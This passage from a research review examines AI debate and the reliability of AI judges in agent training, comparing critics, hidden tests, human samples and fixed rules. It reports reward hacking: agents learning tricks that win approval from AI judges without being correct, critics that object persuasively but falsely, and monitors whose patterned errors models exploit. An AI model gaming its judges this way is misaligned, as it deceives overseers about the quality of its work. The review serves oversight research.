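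Wells and colleagues think the critic behaves this way because it always gains when a solution is rejected and because it has the last word. Both are also true in Kenton and colleagues' main version, so they can't fully explain why the results differ. The shorter critiques are a likely reason, particularly since DeepMind's critic also dominated the debate when it had no word limit. The judges and problems differed as well, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Wells and colleagues also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the judge alone, so their comparison of the two is less reliable.

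### Earlier debates and cheaper substitutes

Earlier studies mostly measured whether debate made the judge more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single advocate argues for an assigned answer. Debate led to better verdicts, but the researchers did not train the debaters. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to train debaters, but the training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

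*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success with debate training. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single model to argue without an opponent did not improve it.

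After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. But there was little sign that rebuttals helped. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's case, compared with 77% for debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge reading both sides. The debaters also had to defend assigned answers, so the study doesn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

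Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tests a substitute for expensive training runs. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions without a critic sometimes lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reduced this effect on programming tasks and formal proofs. Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference.

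DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that training the critic matters, since debates with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. A proposer that trains for long enough may learn what a fixed critic overlooks, but it can't learn anything from selection among 50 finished solutions. Arcadia's main results also cover only 28 problems, so a modest benefit from better critiques could have gone unnoticed.

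Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debater and judge without training any of them. Debate helped three pairs. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself.

### What can a check know that the judge doesn't?

A check is most useful when it draws on information that the judge lacks and the agent can't influence. A critic adds arguments, but it has its own incentive to mislead, and the judge must still decide whether to accept the critic's arguments or the agent's.

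| Check | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | The correct answer or result | Bad reasoning that happened to work |
| Hidden tests | Results on cases outside the training set | Anything the tests leave out |
| Human sample | People's verdicts on some outputs | Rare errors, and errors that also persuade people |
| Fresh judge | A second opinion | Mistakes that AI judges share |
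| Fixed rule | A verdict that no argument can change | Anything the rule doesn't cover |

Real outcomes provide the most independent information. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially answered 61% of school mathematics problems correctly. After 150 training steps in which it was rewarded for correct answers, it reached 65%. When it was trained under five different AI judges instead, it ended between 43% and 61%. A smaller model made no clear progress with either kind of reward, so training on real outcomes doesn't guarantee improvement.

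Hidden tests need answers from a source other than the judge. In DeepMind's experiment, the judge's approval was almost as high on new problems as on the training problems, because the same tricks work on any problem. A developer who tested the policy on new problems but had the same judge grade its answers would have missed the decline in accuracy.

People can catch errors that AI judges share. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two AI judges that agreed on 93.6% of attempts. People then judged a small set of these attempts, chosen mainly because they were difficult. The two AI judges agreed with each other on 23 attempts in this set, and people agreed with them on 18 of those. This sample is too small and unusual to estimate the judges' overall error rate, but it shows that two judges can agree and be wrong.

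People also need to check a fairly large sample to be confident in the judge. If they check 50 randomly chosen outputs that the judge accepted and find no mistakes, up to about 6% of all accepted outputs could still be wrong. Checking only the outputs on which AI judges disagree would save time but miss the errors the judges share.

Testing an agent with a fresh judge, one it wasn't trained with, can show whether it has merely learned the training judge's quirks. Arnesen and colleagues compared how often successive versions of their models persuaded the training judge and an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants, so the debaters' new skills carried over much better. But every judge in the school mathematics study, including a panel of three, accepted more wrong answers after training, so a fresh judge can also confirm a mistake.

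Developers can also update the judge as the agent changes, or let it check the results itself. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, describes a reward model that learns from the agent's latest attempts. It also describes judges that inspect the environment directly instead of reading a log of what the agent did. For example, a judge that looks for a saved file has better evidence than one that reads the agent's report of saving it. According to the survey, the problem of keeping judges reliable through long training is unsolved.

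Fixed rules take little compute, and persuasive writing doesn't affect them. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. This blocks some invented answers, but not false claims that use the documents' vocabulary. Blocking one known flaw may also lead the agent to another, as Lyu and colleagues found.

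A check's accuracy before training may matter less than whether its errors follow a pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a simulated monitor with random errors could work better than real monitors that were at least as accurate but made errors the model could learn to exploit.

### Fixed rules in a working system

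*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report from September 2026, describes a system that uses several of these checks together. The system improves agents that review contracts and other documents. It rewrites their instructions but doesn't change the model's weights, so this is not training in the strict sense.

One AI model proposes a change to the instructions and another judges it. Fixed rules can reject the change regardless of the judge's verdict, for example if it adds too many examples. The system then tests the agent again and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. It also hides some test cases from the model that proposes changes, and includes "canary" cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

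The report counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Six were changes that the AI judge had approved but that made the agent worse. One of them cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the tests showed how the changes worked in practice, which the judge had not predicted from reading them.

The other seven are harder to interpret. Two proposals broke a limit on examples that was stricter than the one in the model's own instructions, so they may have been harmless. Another appears to be an incident in which, according to the report, the automatic check approved a broken prompt and a person later noticed the fault. We also can't tell from the count how many bad changes passed every check.

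The best evidence that the improvements carried over to new cases comes from a set of 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the system and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden from it. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning the test unchanged could shift the result by one case.

All of this comes from one team using one family of models, mostly on legal and commercial documents and with fewer than 20 cases in most test sets. The report doesn't compare the full system with one that lacks the fixed checks. The principle that an AI judge's approval shouldn't override a failed test probably applies widely, but we don't know how many failures such checks would prevent elsewhere.

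### Which checks suit a contest?

In chess or poker, the rules decide the winner, and neither player can overturn a loss by arguing. However, each game gives only one result for a whole series of moves, and luck may have decided it. Even when the goal is only to measure overall strength, a win rate based on 400 games has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

To check one move, researchers could return to the same position and play many games with each of two possible moves. In a game with hidden cards, they would also need to redeal the unseen cards in ways that fit what the player knew. The rules would determine the result of every game without a judge's opinion. The comparison would still depend on who played the remaining moves, just as the value of France's attack in the Diplomacy example depended on Italy.

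Some of the opponents used for testing should be new to the agent, for the same reason that some test questions should be. An agent that practises against a fixed group of rivals can learn their weaknesses and little else. For example, the program that beat KataGo almost every time had trained only against KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs.

Games against earlier and later versions of the same agent help measure its progress, because when two copies improve together, their win rates against each other may not change. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different points in training, and found that the proposer stopped improving after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%. All these versions came from the same training process, so the test doesn't show how they would do against an unfamiliar opponent. And since an AI judge picked the winners, a higher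 win rate could simply mean that the arguments were more persuasive.

Fixed rules work well for catching illegal moves, wrong arithmetic and offers above a spending limit. A critic might help the judge assess strategy, but a miscounted pot would be much easier to confirm than a claim about what the opponent was planning. None of the debate experiments involved choosing moves in a game.

### Does a reliable judge teach an agent to judge itself?

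A more reliable judge doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, requiring the judge to solve each problem first stopped the inflated scores but did not make the policy more accurate. The debate experiments did not measure whether a better judge improves the agent's self-evaluation. Kenton and colleagues tested the judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers, but they did not ask the proposer how likely its answers were to be right. Neither Wells and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues report such a test.

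There is reason to expect some benefit, because the critic examines solutions written by a copy of itself, which is close to self-evaluation, and both roles share the same weights. But the critic's reward never depends on whether its objection is true. By late training it rarely conceded, even though most solutions were correct. A critic that objects to everything gives no information about which answers are wrong. The model may still reach a more honest view in its private reasoning, which neither the judge nor its opponent can see.

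In a separate DeepMind experiment, the critic learned to recognise errors reasonably well when it was rewarded for correctly saying whether each answer was right. The researchers trained only the critic, on solutions from a frozen model. It progressed slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the AI judge of the correct verdict. The first reward was based on known correct answers, not AI feedback, and neither version of the critic judged its own solutions.

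*MADA-RL* (2026) also ties the critic's reward to correct answers. Several models answer a question, and the critic then reads their answers and gives its own. The main part of its training signal is

$$2\,(R - a)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $a$ is the share of the other models' answers that were right. If a quarter of them were right, a correct critic gets 1.5. If they were all right, it gets 0 for agreeing and −2 for a wrong answer. Unlike DeepMind's debating critic, it gains nothing from a persuasive but false objection. Its signal still contains no reward for stating accurately how confident it is, as the Brier-score methods do.
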